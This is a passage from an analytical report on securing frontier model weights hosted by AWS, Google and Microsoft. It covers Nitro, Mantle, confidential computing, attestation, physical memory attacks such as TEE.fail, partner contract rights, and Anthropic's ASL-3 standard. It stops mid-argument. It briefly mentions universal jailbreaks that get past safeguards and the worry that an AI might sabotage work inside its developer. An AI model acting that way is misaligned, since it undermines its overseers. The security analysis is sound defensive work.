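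There seems to be no public information on who holds the keys to Claude and GPT on Bedrock. AWS runs both models in its own deployment accounts, so AWS probably holds them.

### The Nitro System

AWS's protection against its own staff depends mostly on the Nitro System, a set of custom chips and software in its servers. Cloud companies use a program called a hypervisor to divide each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. Normally, an administrator who controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine on the server. AWS built the Nitro hypervisor with no way to log in, and moved storage, networking and management to separate Nitro cards. Another chip guards against unauthorised changes to the firmware, the software that starts the server.

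According to AWS, nobody, however senior, can log in to a Nitro server or read the memory of the virtual machines on it. Staff do maintenance through a limited set of commands, none of which give access to customer data. AWS has also put these restrictions into its service terms (Wilson, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, 2026).

In late 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security company, to review these claims. The French edition of NCC Group's report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), assesses seven of them. The most important for weights are that AWS employees cannot log in to the servers, that no maintenance command can read what customers have on them, and that the servers run only software that AWS has tested and signed. NCC Group judged that the design fully supported all seven. It also found no emergency procedure for bypassing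 the controls, the kind of "break glass" access that worried RAND's experts.

However, NCC Group reviewed only the design. It interviewed several of AWS's senior engineers, read documents that AWS provided and watched demonstrations by screen sharing. It did no hands-on testing, and the review did not cover the hypervisor's software, the Nitro cards or physical security. Redford and Kuan say that NCC Group cannot confirm that AWS built the system as designed. They also give no assurance about later changes, whether AWS chooses to make them or is forced to.

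The review is good evidence that AWS did not leave a back door for its staff in the design. It is much weaker evidence that the system has no exploitable bugs, and it does not address what AWS could do if it changed the design.

NCC Group also concluded that a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure, partly because quotas limit how many machines one person can affect. These quotas protect against outages better than against weight theft, because a thief who somehow got past the other controls would need only the few machines that hold one copy of the weights.

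AWS has since produced stronger evidence for part of the system. In 2026 it released the Nitro Isolation Engine, the component of the hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart. AWS used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification for every input. A computer has checked the 330,000-line proof.

Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof assumes the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) work correctly. The proof covers the main operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. AWS launched the engine on servers with its Graviton5 processor, and Saidi does not mention servers with AI chips.

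### Mantle, the serving system behind Bedrock

Nitro keeps AWS's infrastructure staff out of customers' virtual machines. But AWS's Bedrock team is in effect the customer, because it owns the accounts in which Bedrock's models run. Customers can normally log in to their own virtual machines, so Nitro alone would not keep the Bedrock team away from the weights.

AWS addressed staff access in Mantle, a new serving system for Bedrock that it described in December 2025. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, no AWS operator can sign in to the machines. Mantle has none of the usual tools for remote access, and it accepts only software updates with a valid signature. The services that handle weights also produce attestations, which are hardware-signed reports of the software a machine is running.

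Mantle originally covered only some of Bedrock's models, but now appears to cover them all. Customers can send requests to Bedrock through two addresses, and AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that both use Mantle. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* says that all models on the service benefit from the "zero operator access" design.

Most of AWS's promises about Mantle concern customers' prompts. In describing Mantle, AWS mentions weights only when it explains which services produce attestations. But the barriers that protect prompts should also protect weights, because an employee who cannot sign in to a machine cannot easily copy anything from it.

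AWS does not say whether Anthropic or OpenAI can check Mantle's attestations, or whether they could refuse to release the weights if a check failed. If only AWS checks the attestations, they can alert AWS to a rogue employee or a tampered machine, but they do not protect a developer from AWS itself.

Mantle also seems to have had no public outside review. Wilson's list of independent validation for Nitro consists of NCC Group's review, two of AWS's own white papers and AWS's service terms.

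### How confidential computing releases weights only to approved software

Confidential computing could give developers a check of their own. A processor with this feature can create an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system and the hypervisor cannot read. Without it, the company that supplies the server can read anything in the server's main memory, as Cohere's *Security Model* notes. (Cohere is a Canadian developer that sells a service based on confidential computing.)

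An enclave is not much use unless the developer can tell a real one from a fake. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, this works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in cloud storage. A key service holds the key.
2. The developer and the host agree on the program that will load and run the model. They calculate its "measurement", a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
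3. The host starts the program in an enclave. The hardware measures the program and signs an attestation that contains the result. The attestation also includes a temporary public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this enclave can read.
4. The key service checks that the signature is genuine and that the measurement matches the approved program.
5. If so, the key service encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
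6. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips.

The host's software carries the file and the messages but cannot read them. If the host swaps in a program that saves a copy of the weights, the measurement changes and the key service will not release the key.

This works only if the approved program is trustworthy, because it has full access to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the developer and the host both inspect its source code, build the program separately, and check that they get the same result. If only the host builds it, the developer cannot be sure that the finished program matches the code it inspected.

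The developer still has to trust several other things. The hardware must measure programs correctly, and nobody must have stolen the key it uses to sign attestations. The approved program must have no serious bugs, and the key service must stop accepting old versions once someone finds a flaw in them. The people who run the key service must be honest and careful with their passwords.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a similar arrangement for running a developer's private weights on someone else's machines. The arrangement is meant to stop anyone with privileged access to the host's servers, storage or network from reading the weights with normal tools. NVIDIA explicitly does not claim protection against physical attacks, a compromised administrator of the key service, or side channels, in which an attacker learns secrets from indirect signs such as how a program uses the processor.

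Side channels are a practical problem. *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't* describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack that reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a virtual machine protected by Intel's technology. Prompts are tiny compared with a model's weights, though.

Products also differ in how much a developer has to trust the host. Intel's and AMD's versions aim to protect a virtual machine from the hypervisor. AWS's equivalent, Nitro Enclaves, relies on the hypervisor for protection, so users have to assume that the hypervisor is not malicious, as the security company Trail of Bits explains in *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024).

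### Do these protections cover the AI chips?

An enclave on the server's main processor protects the weights only until they move to the AI chips, where they are held most of the time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the protection. In the first, the AI chip has its own enclave, which receives encrypted weights, keeps the readable version in the chip's private memory and turns off debugging features that someone could use to look inside. In the second, the chip has no enclave, so the server gives the main processor's enclave exclusive use of the chip. They warn that the second approach is "not airtight", partly because the weights travel to the chip unencrypted.

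Nvidia's chips can use the first approach. The H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, according to Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), and later generations support it too. But the main processor also handles the weights, so it needs an enclave as well.

The links between the chips need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these links out of their design. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, announced in January 2026, encrypts the links across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. VentureBeat calls it the first system to extend confidential computing to the processors, the GPUs and the links between them across a whole rack. If so, the previous-generation GB300 racks that run Claude on Azure cannot offer the same protection.

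There is little public evidence about Amazon's Trainium. Wilson's slides state that AWS enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators "by design", but they do not explain how AWS protects the chips' memory or whether the chips can produce attestations. Nitro may well prevent staff from reading Trainium's memory through the server, since staff cannot log in to the server. That would be closer to the second approach, in which the machine around the chip provides the protection.

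Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1's newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, written after November 2025. Claude also runs on TPUs, so even if Anthropic fully protected the copies on Nvidia's GPUs, a thief could try to steal the copies on TPUs.

### What the hyperscalers use and what they sell

All three hyperscalers sell some form of confidential computing, but they don't necessarily use it to serve frontier models. The next table separates what each company sells from what it uses to serve those models, as of late 2026.

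| Company | Publicly described use with advanced models | Examples of what it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Mantle, for all models on Bedrock, including Claude and GPT | Nitro Enclaves; attestation for rented servers |
| Google | Private AI Compute, for its own Gemini models; confidential Nvidia GPUs, for Apple's models | Confidential virtual machines, including some with Nvidia GPUs |
| Microsoft | No clear public account for GPT or Claude | Confidential virtual machines on Azure |

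In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which lets people use Gemini models in the cloud without exposing their data to the rest of Google. Some of its main services run in enclaves on AMD processors, and Google uses attestation to check the machines before they exchange data, according to InfoQ (2025). But Google developed Gemini, so the system does not need to protect another developer's weights from Google.

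Apple's arrangement with Google is a better test of whether a company can use a cloud without trusting it. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would run some of its AI models on Google Cloud. Its Private Cloud Compute service had previously run only in Apple's own data centres. Apple combines confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Intel's processors with a Google security chip.

To avoid relying on Google's word that the machines are genuine, Apple keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware that the service uses. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the attestation for any component that could leak users' data must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) points out that compromising only Intel, Nvidia or Google would therefore not be enough to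 fake the attestation. Apple also plans to publish all the software that runs on these machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

The arrangement is meant to protect Apple's users' data. Apple has little reason to keep the weights from Google, because the two companies built the models together. But the arrangement suggests that a developer could serve a large model from enclaves on another company's cloud, at least on Nvidia's chips.

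Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to have announced anything comparable for Claude or GPT. They may use such protections without saying so, because companies often keep security details secret. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an online essay from December 2025, gave a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch services of this kind by mid-2027, which implies that its author did not think they already had.

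### Attacks on encrypted memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the hardware behind confidential computing: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the server, because the attacker has to attach a device that intercepts data going to and from main memory.

Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5 and so affects the latest products, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, according to SecurityWeek. The equipment costs less than $1,000.

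TEE.fail extracted secret keys from protected machines. The Hacker News (2025) reported that these sometimes included the keys that sign attestations, even on machines with the latest security updates. TEE.fail also showed that an attacker could use stolen attestation keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protections, because those rely on the main processor's enclave.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem, according to SC Media. Both consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to prevent.

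For weights, the theft of an attestation key is probably a bigger danger than someone reading a server's main memory. The weights are mostly in the AI chips' own memory, which manufacturers build into the same package as the processor, and the three attacks do not target it. But a key service uses attestations to determine which machines may have the weights. If an attacker can forge one, the service may release the decryption key to an unprotected machine. A single compromised server could then endanger the encrypted copies in other data centres too.

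The attacks targeted Intel's and AMD's technology, so they do not show whether AWS's Nitro has a similar weakness. NCC Group's review does not answer that question either, because it excluded physical attackers.

### A technician, an administrator and the company itself

How well these barriers work depends on who is trying to take the weights. The easiest person to stop is a technician who acts alone and can touch the machines but has no special login. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* states that AWS strictly controls entry to its sites and buildings. A technician who is inside and steals a storage drive gets only encrypted data, and removing an AI chip cuts its power, which normally erases its memory.

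The technician would instead have to tamper with a running server without being seen by colleagues or recorded on camera. The TEE.fail attack is cheap, so money is not much of an obstacle, but the technician would still need expert skills and enough time alone with the right machine. They would also need a copy of the encrypted weights, because a stolen key is useless without them.

A compromised administrator, by contrast, has a powerful login and doesn't need to enter the building. The administrator might be a spy or an honest employee whose password someone has stolen. Nitro and Mantle are well suited to this threat because they limit what even the most senior operators can do. Enclaves also help by keeping the weights unreadable to anyone who controls the rest of the server.

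The key service is the main gap, because an administrator who can edit its rules may be able to approve a program of their own. The developer can reduce this danger by running the key service itself or by requiring several people to approve each change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every decryption. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when the serving system needs to load the weights.

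The hardest case is when the host itself takes the weights, for example because its executives decide to take a partner's model or a government orders them to hand it over. Most of the barriers described so far are rules that the host enforces on its employees, and a company can change its own rules. AWS's statement that nobody can log in to a Nitro server describes the software that AWS currently installs. AWS could write, sign and install a version that allows logins, and the servers would accept it as genuine.

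Attestation is supposed to expose such a change, but it is only as trustworthy as the company that signs it. In *PCC* (2024), its assessment of Apple's original Private Cloud Compute, Trail of Bits argued that the attestations gave users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. Amazon is in a similar position with Bedrock. Its subsidiary Annapurna Labs makes both the Nitro hardware and the Trainium chips, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*. If AWS secretly changed the software on these machines, a developer would be relying on AWS's own hardware to report it. Google likewise designs the TPUs in its data centres.

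Chips from an independent manufacturer would make this harder. If Nvidia signs the GPU's attestation and Intel signs the main processor's, the host cannot forge them just by changing its own software. It would have to steal the manufacturers' keys, find a flaw in their products or attack the hardware physically.

But the host is also best placed to carry out a physical attack. It owns the servers, employs the guards and controls the cameras, and it can take a machine away for as long as it likes. Apple's record of Google's hardware should expose unfamiliar machines, but it might not help if Google extracted the keys from a machine already in the record. Developers could limit the host's physical access by using purpose-built sites with their own guards, but ordinary cloud regions are not set up this way.

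A cloud company has strong reasons not to steal a partner's model. Many employees would have to take part or ignore the theft, any of them could report it, and the company would risk criminal charges and the loss of its other customers' trust. These reasons are weaker if a government orders the company to cooperate and keep quiet. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asks what would happen to Apple's guarantees if Google had to comply with a government request that did not apply to Apple. He is concerned about users' data, but a developer with weights on a foreign or domestic cloud faces the same problem.

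## What rights do Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold over partner models?

A cloud company has less reason to steal a model if its contract already lets it use the weights. Microsoft has had broad rights to OpenAI's models for years, and those rights run through 2032. Amazon's and Google's rights over Anthropic's models are mostly secret. However, US officials obtained the companies' documents in 2024, studied three partnerships, and found that at least two gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology.

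### Serving a model, using it and holding a copy

Permission to serve a model lets a cloud company run it for customers and charge them for it. A licence to use or modify the model also lets the company build it into its own products or train it further for new purposes. Possession means only that a copy of the weights is on the company's machines.

A company can have one of these without the others. Microsoft sold access to Claude for about seven months before the model ran on Azure. AWS almost certainly holds copies of Claude for Bedrock, but there is no public sign that it is allowed to modify them. A company can also have a licence to a model without ever asking the developer to deliver the model.

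Model weights are harder to protect when a cloud company is licensed to modify the model than when it may only serve it. Serving can be almost fully automatic, so AWS could design Mantle, Bedrock's serving system, to keep all of its staff out. Engineers who adapt a model have to run experiments, compare versions and find out why a training run failed. A company can automate some of this work, but a research team usually wants to work with the weights directly. Its experiments can also produce more full-size copies, each of which may be nearly as useful to a thief as the original.

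### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft and OpenAI have published more about their agreement than Anthropic and its cloud partners have about theirs, but mainly in short announcements that summarise the contract.

In January 2025, Microsoft stated that its contract with OpenAI ran through 2030. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products such as its Copilot assistant. OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to its models, ran only on Azure.

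Microsoft also gave OpenAI more freedom to choose where it trained. It kept only a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, meaning that OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. It also approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training. OpenAI could then train a model in a cluster that Microsoft did not run, but to sell the model through the API, it still had to put the weights on Microsoft's Azure machines, no matter how secure the training cluster was.

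Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's rights to models and products now lasted through 2032 and covered models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. For those models, the rights came "with appropriate safety guardrails", which OpenAI did not describe.

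The agreement set an earlier end date for "research IP", the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop its models. Microsoft's rights to these would end in 2030, or sooner if a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. This earlier date did not apply to the weights.

| What Microsoft had rights to | Counted as research IP? | When the rights end |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | No | After 2032 |
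| Confidential development methods | Yes | After 2030, or at confirmed AGI if sooner |
| Models meant only for internal use or research | Yes | After 2030, or at confirmed AGI if sooner |
| Weights, model architecture, inference code and fine-tuning code | No | Not stated separately, presumably after 2032 |

The last row covers most of what a company needs to run and adapt a model without the developer's help. Microsoft has rights to the weights, the architecture and the software that runs the model. A thief who gets only the weights may have to work out the architecture and write that software.

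Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described the company's position in similar terms in November 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. If OpenAI disappeared, Nadella said, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

The October agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI was declared, the resulting models would be subject to limits on computing power, which OpenAI described as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The companies therefore expected that Microsoft's own researchers might build on OpenAI's technology, a much broader use than answering customers' requests.

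Under the October terms, Microsoft also had rights to the models OpenAI kept for internal use. A developer may keep a model to itself because it is unfinished, too dangerous to sell or most valuable for the developer's own research. These models are especially relevant to the security of training clusters because no customer uses them, so their weights might otherwise never leave the developer's systems.

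It is unclear exactly what these rights included. OpenAI counted internal models as research IP but excluded "model weights" from that category. Microsoft's rights to an internal model's weights may end when its rights to research IP do, or they may last as long as its rights to other weights. In either case, having rights to a model does not mean that Microsoft has a copy. OpenAI did not say whether Microsoft had asked for or received the weights of an internal model.

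In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again. Microsoft announced that it would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but that the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could now sell all its products on any cloud.

Ending the exclusivity reduced Microsoft's commercial advantage, but the announcement did not reduce its access to the models, and Microsoft kept its licence. The change also allowed other hosts to receive copies. OpenAI's models have since reached Amazon Bedrock, so there is now a second large host to consider when assessing their security.

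Microsoft did not mention research IP or internal models in the April announcement. The October terms may still apply, since companies often leave parts of a contract alone when they amend it. But under the October terms, OpenAI's revenue-share payments were to end once the panel confirmed AGI, and the amendment made them independent of OpenAI's technological progress. The companies may have changed the end date for research IP too, because it depended on the same panel. Outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft still has rights to models that OpenAI never sells.

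### What US officials found in the companies' documents

The best evidence on partnerships other than Microsoft's comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection. In January 2024, it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to answer questions about their partnerships and hand over documents. The companies provided information until September 2024. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the agency's technology staff, draws on these internal documents and on public statements.

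The study covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. To protect trade secrets, staff combined or anonymised many of their findings and blacked out parts of the text. The study therefore does not show which partner holds which rights, except for those the companies had already made public. It also describes the partnerships as they were in 2024, and at least Microsoft's has changed a great deal since.

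FTC staff found that "multiple partnerships" gave cloud companies access to some of the developers' core technologies, a term that covers models, training methods and source code. In some cases, the cloud companies had the right "to test or commercialize" these technologies. One of the three partnerships is with OpenAI and the other two are with Anthropic, so if "multiple" means at least two, Amazon, Google or both had access to some of Anthropic's core technology.

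This does not prove that either company may use Claude's weights as it likes. The technology could have been source code or training methods rather than weights, and "commercialize" could just mean selling Claude through Bedrock or Vertex AI. The right to test or commercialize might also have existed in only one partnership, perhaps Microsoft's. But cloud companies also got direct access to the specifications of leading models and to the methods for developing, testing and deploying them, which is more than a company would need just to resell a model.

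At least one partnership also allowed employees of one company to join teams at the other, where they could spend most of their working time and develop products together. One company called these embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and IP. Another document described an interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner on faster inference, fine-tuning, training and new model architectures.

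An engineer who makes a model run faster on a new chip may need access to its weights, or at least to the software that handles them. This makes the engineer an insider who answers to two companies. One company may have done the background check while the other controls the login. If the engineer changes jobs, both companies have to be told to remove the access. A training cluster with strict rules for its own staff can still be exposed if the rules for a partner's engineers are looser.

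At least one cloud company also had access to the outputs of its partner's model and planned to train its own models on them. An outside attacker who wants to copy a model by training on its outputs has to pose as an ordinary customer and avoid detection, but a cloud partner with this access may not have to hide anything.

### How a parity clause can force a developer to share a model

Some of the agreements that the FTC studied have "parity" clauses, which require a developer to treat a cloud partner as well as it treats other clouds or its own service. According to FTC staff, the developer in at least one partnership effectively could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud, or attract customers to its own API by offering substantially better models there.

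Suppose a developer bound by such a clause finishes a model that is unusually good at hacking. The developer has one very secure site and wants to serve the model only from there for six months, while its cloud partner improves security. The clause would rule this out, because the developer's direct customers would have a better model than the cloud's customers. The developer could give the cloud company the weights anyway, sell the model to nobody or ask for an exception. If it asks, the decision depends partly on the cloud company, which earns money by selling the model and may think its security is already good enough.

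If the clause requires the model to launch in both places on the same day, the cloud company must receive the weights beforehand and have its protections ready by then. A developer that finds a weakness in those protections just before launch would have to delay its own release too.

One cloud company told FTC staff, or wrote in a document it gave them, that its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time, and that it had also sought parity on features, prices, marketing and the regions where models were available. The study does not establish whether it got all of this. Regional parity could increase the number of copies of the weights, unless the cloud company routes requests elsewhere.

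A parity clause might leave the developer two ways to protect a sensitive model. First, the clause seems to apply only to models that the developer releases, so the developer could probably still use an unreleased model internally. Second, the clause might not require the developer to give the cloud company the weights. With Claude Platform on AWS and the "hosted on Anthropic" version in Microsoft Foundry, customers buy through a cloud company while Anthropic runs the model. Whether that kind of listing satisfies the clause depends on wording that the companies have not published. If it does, a developer could offer the same model everywhere and serve it only from its own systems.

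Microsoft's April 2026 announcement contains the clearest public example of a similar rule. OpenAI has to release its products on Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support" the features they need. Microsoft mentioned no other exception for a model that OpenAI would rather keep off Azure for security reasons, though the contract may contain one.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such clauses change what developers do. Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model with strong hacking skills, was available through Amazon and Google from its first day. A parity clause could explain this, but so could Anthropic's wish to reach organisations that defend important software and already use those clouds. FTC staff also found evidence that one developer intended to prioritise cloud marketplaces over its own service. A parity clause adds little for a developer with that plan until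 the developer builds a model it wants to distribute differently.

### What Anthropic's stock market filing discloses

Anthropic has had to publish more about its cloud partners since it applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq. On 26 October it submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies must file before selling shares to the US public, and it amended the filing in November. The filing is informative about money and ownership, but much less is public about what the cloud companies may do with Claude.

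Marketplaces run by cloud companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Total revenue was about $16.3 billion, so roughly $7.8 billion came through them. The cloud companies may not have run the model for all of these sales, but leaving the marketplaces would put nearly half of Anthropic's revenue at risk.

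The cloud companies also earn money from each sale. In 2025, Amazon and Google received about $351 million in distribution fees, or 16 cents for every dollar of Claude sales through their clouds. The figures come from 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article based on Reuters' reporting on an earlier, confidential draft of the filing.

Anthropic's amended IPO filing also commits it to spending at least $121.3 billion on computing power from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $44.9 billion from Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the cloud companies deliver it.

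These commitments are for computing power and do not by themselves require Anthropic to put Claude on a marketplace. It could use the chips for training, or run Claude on them itself. But the commitments weaken Anthropic's position in a dispute about security. If it decided one cloud was no longer safe enough for its weights, it might have to pay for both the capacity there and replacement capacity elsewhere, unless the contract lets it leave for security reasons.

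Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, and Google has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic goes public. The shares carry little voting power that the cloud companies could use to demand access to the weights. Amazon's most recent purchases were of non-voting shares, and Google's option is for Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. In the filing, Anthropic describes the holders of Class N shares as mainly "strategic business partners". Its co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust will choose most of the directors.

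The cloud companies' financial influence is probably greater. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Some of Amazon's funding also depends on milestones. If Anthropic kept a popular model off the marketplaces for security reasons, it could lose sales, which might make Google's targets harder to meet. The targets are secret, so it is impossible to say how much pressure they create.

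Anthropic attached 33 documents to the October filing. Rijo's list includes financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom, as well as office leases, employee share plans and a chip lease. It doesn't include a marketplace agreement or a licence to Claude. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, which US rules allow for information that a company treats as confidential and not material.

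There seems to be no public document that settles the following questions for Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds:

- May the cloud company test, modify or study the weights, or only serve the model?
- How soon must it tell Anthropic about a suspected break-in?
- Must it delete a copy when it stops serving a model, and prove that it has?
- Can Anthropic withhold a new model because the cloud's security is too weak?

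A parity clause could make the last of these especially important. The contracts may cover all four, and there are good reasons to keep some security terms secret. But customers, investors and governments cannot rely on protections they have no way to see.

### Licensed access at a company that builds rival models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply computing power to Anthropic and sell its models. In the filing, Anthropic names all three as both cloud providers and competitors. According to the article by 龙, Anthropic also acknowledged in the earlier draft that depending on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and make it harder to get computing power. Cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could influence how they allocate chips and how hard they promote Claude.

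Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI. In October 2025 it owned about 27% of the company, a stake worth around $135 billion, and OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also develops its own models.

| Partnership | Publicly known rights over the models | Main gap in public knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Licence to models and products through 2032 | Whether it still covers internal models |
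| Amazon and Anthropic | Amazon serves Claude on Bedrock | Whether Amazon may use or modify the weights |
| Google and Anthropic | Google sells Claude through its cloud | Whether Google may use or modify the weights |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Microsoft sells Claude, which Anthropic runs | What access Microsoft has to the copies on Azure |

A cloud company that uses weights as its contract allows is not stealing them, because the developer agreed to the arrangement in return for money, chips or customers. But a licence can make theft by someone else easier. If Microsoft's engineers adapt an OpenAI model for Copilot, the weights may have to be on development systems as well as serving machines. More people then have a legitimate reason to work with the weights, and OpenAI does not hire those people or run their computers.

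Cloud companies that build their own models also compete with their partners, and the engineers who work on those models are among the people best able to learn from a partner's weights and methods. One cloud company described its partnership in internal documents as a "bridge" to becoming a significant developer of such models itself, according to the FTC study. The companies can separate the team that handles a partner's model from the team that builds a rival one, but embedded engineers and shared technical information make the separation harder to maintain. An engineer who moves between the teams can pass on a useful training method without taking any files.

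Contracts, reputation and equity stakes are strong reasons to doubt that a cloud company would deliberately steal a partner's model. Amazon would damage a company in which it has invested $18 billion, and Microsoft would risk part of a stake worth far more. Either could face a lawsuit and lose other customers. The developer could also refuse to supply its next model. Since new models quickly overtake old ones, a cloud company would probably lose more by missing the next model than it gained by stealing the current one.

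A broad licence gives a cloud provider even less reason to steal a partner's weights. Microsoft can already use OpenAI's models in its own products, so it would gain little by taking the weights illegally.

These incentives are much weaker for individuals. An employee who sells a copy of the weights to a foreign government does not bear Amazon's losses, and neither does a hacker who steals an engineer's password. Equity may lead a cloud company to spend more on security to protect its investment, but the developer still depends on how well the company spends that money.

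Equity is also a weak deterrent against uses in a grey area. If a cloud company learns from a partner's model how to make its own slightly better, the partner's value may hardly change, while the cloud company gets the whole benefit. A contract can forbid this, but the partner would have to notice it and prove where the idea came from. On Bedrock, the partner would need AWS's records to start looking.

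## Do developers' security promises and the law cover the clouds?

Anthropic promises to protect Claude's weights on other companies' clouds to the same standard as on its own systems. But the promise excludes some of the people best placed to steal the weights, and Anthropic has not made clear whether the cloud companies' staff are among them. European rules cover weights in cloud data centres, though they mostly put the duty on the developer rather than the host. California's law requires developers to publish and follow their security practices, but lets them choose how strong those practices are.

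### The ASL-3 Security Standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing the most serious risks from its models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It therefore applied stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One part, the ASL-3 Security Standard, is meant to protect the model's weights from theft.

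The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out which attackers this meant.

| Attacker | In scope? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups and terrorists | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
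| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown software flaws | No |
| "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time | No |
| Insiders working for a state | No |

This is close to SL3 on RAND's scale, but SL3 covers insiders in general, and ASL-3 leaves out the ones with the most access.

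The policy also had a clause on "third-party environments", which required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even on a partner's systems, where the safeguards might differ. In the May 2025 report, Anthropic says that partners must have equivalent security controls and lists nine, including audit logs, code review by several people, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and protections against insiders.

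The list does not include physical security, confidential computing, or limits on how much data can leave a system. Anthropic considered those data limits the most unusual control it had adopted itself. The list may only be a summary, and the contracts may require more. Anthropic did not explain who checks that partners comply.

### The change of 14 May 2025

Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before it released Opus 4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May and excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the threats the standard covers. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision to a footnote.

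Anthropic argued in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that models at this level did not need protection against these people. In the weapons scenario that worried Anthropic, large numbers of people use a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably gets past the safeguards, than from theft, so the few employees who could steal the weights would not change the risk much. ASL-3 also applied to models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic's main concern was that the AI itself might sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

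Critics replied that the change could also weaken protection against outsiders, because hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. Criminal gangs are in scope, but a gang that hijacks the account of an engineer who can request the weights has the access of a sophisticated insider. At Anthropic, one hijacked account would not normally be enough, because any employee who wanted access to weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically.

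The critics' other main objection was that people might steal a model for its commercial value. A stolen model could spread to the users Anthropic was worried about, whatever the thief's motive.

### Habryka's argument that Anthropic broke its promise

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that works on AI safety, argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy because of where it hosted Claude. His argument has four premises:

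1. Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Claude's weights run in these companies' ordinary data centres.
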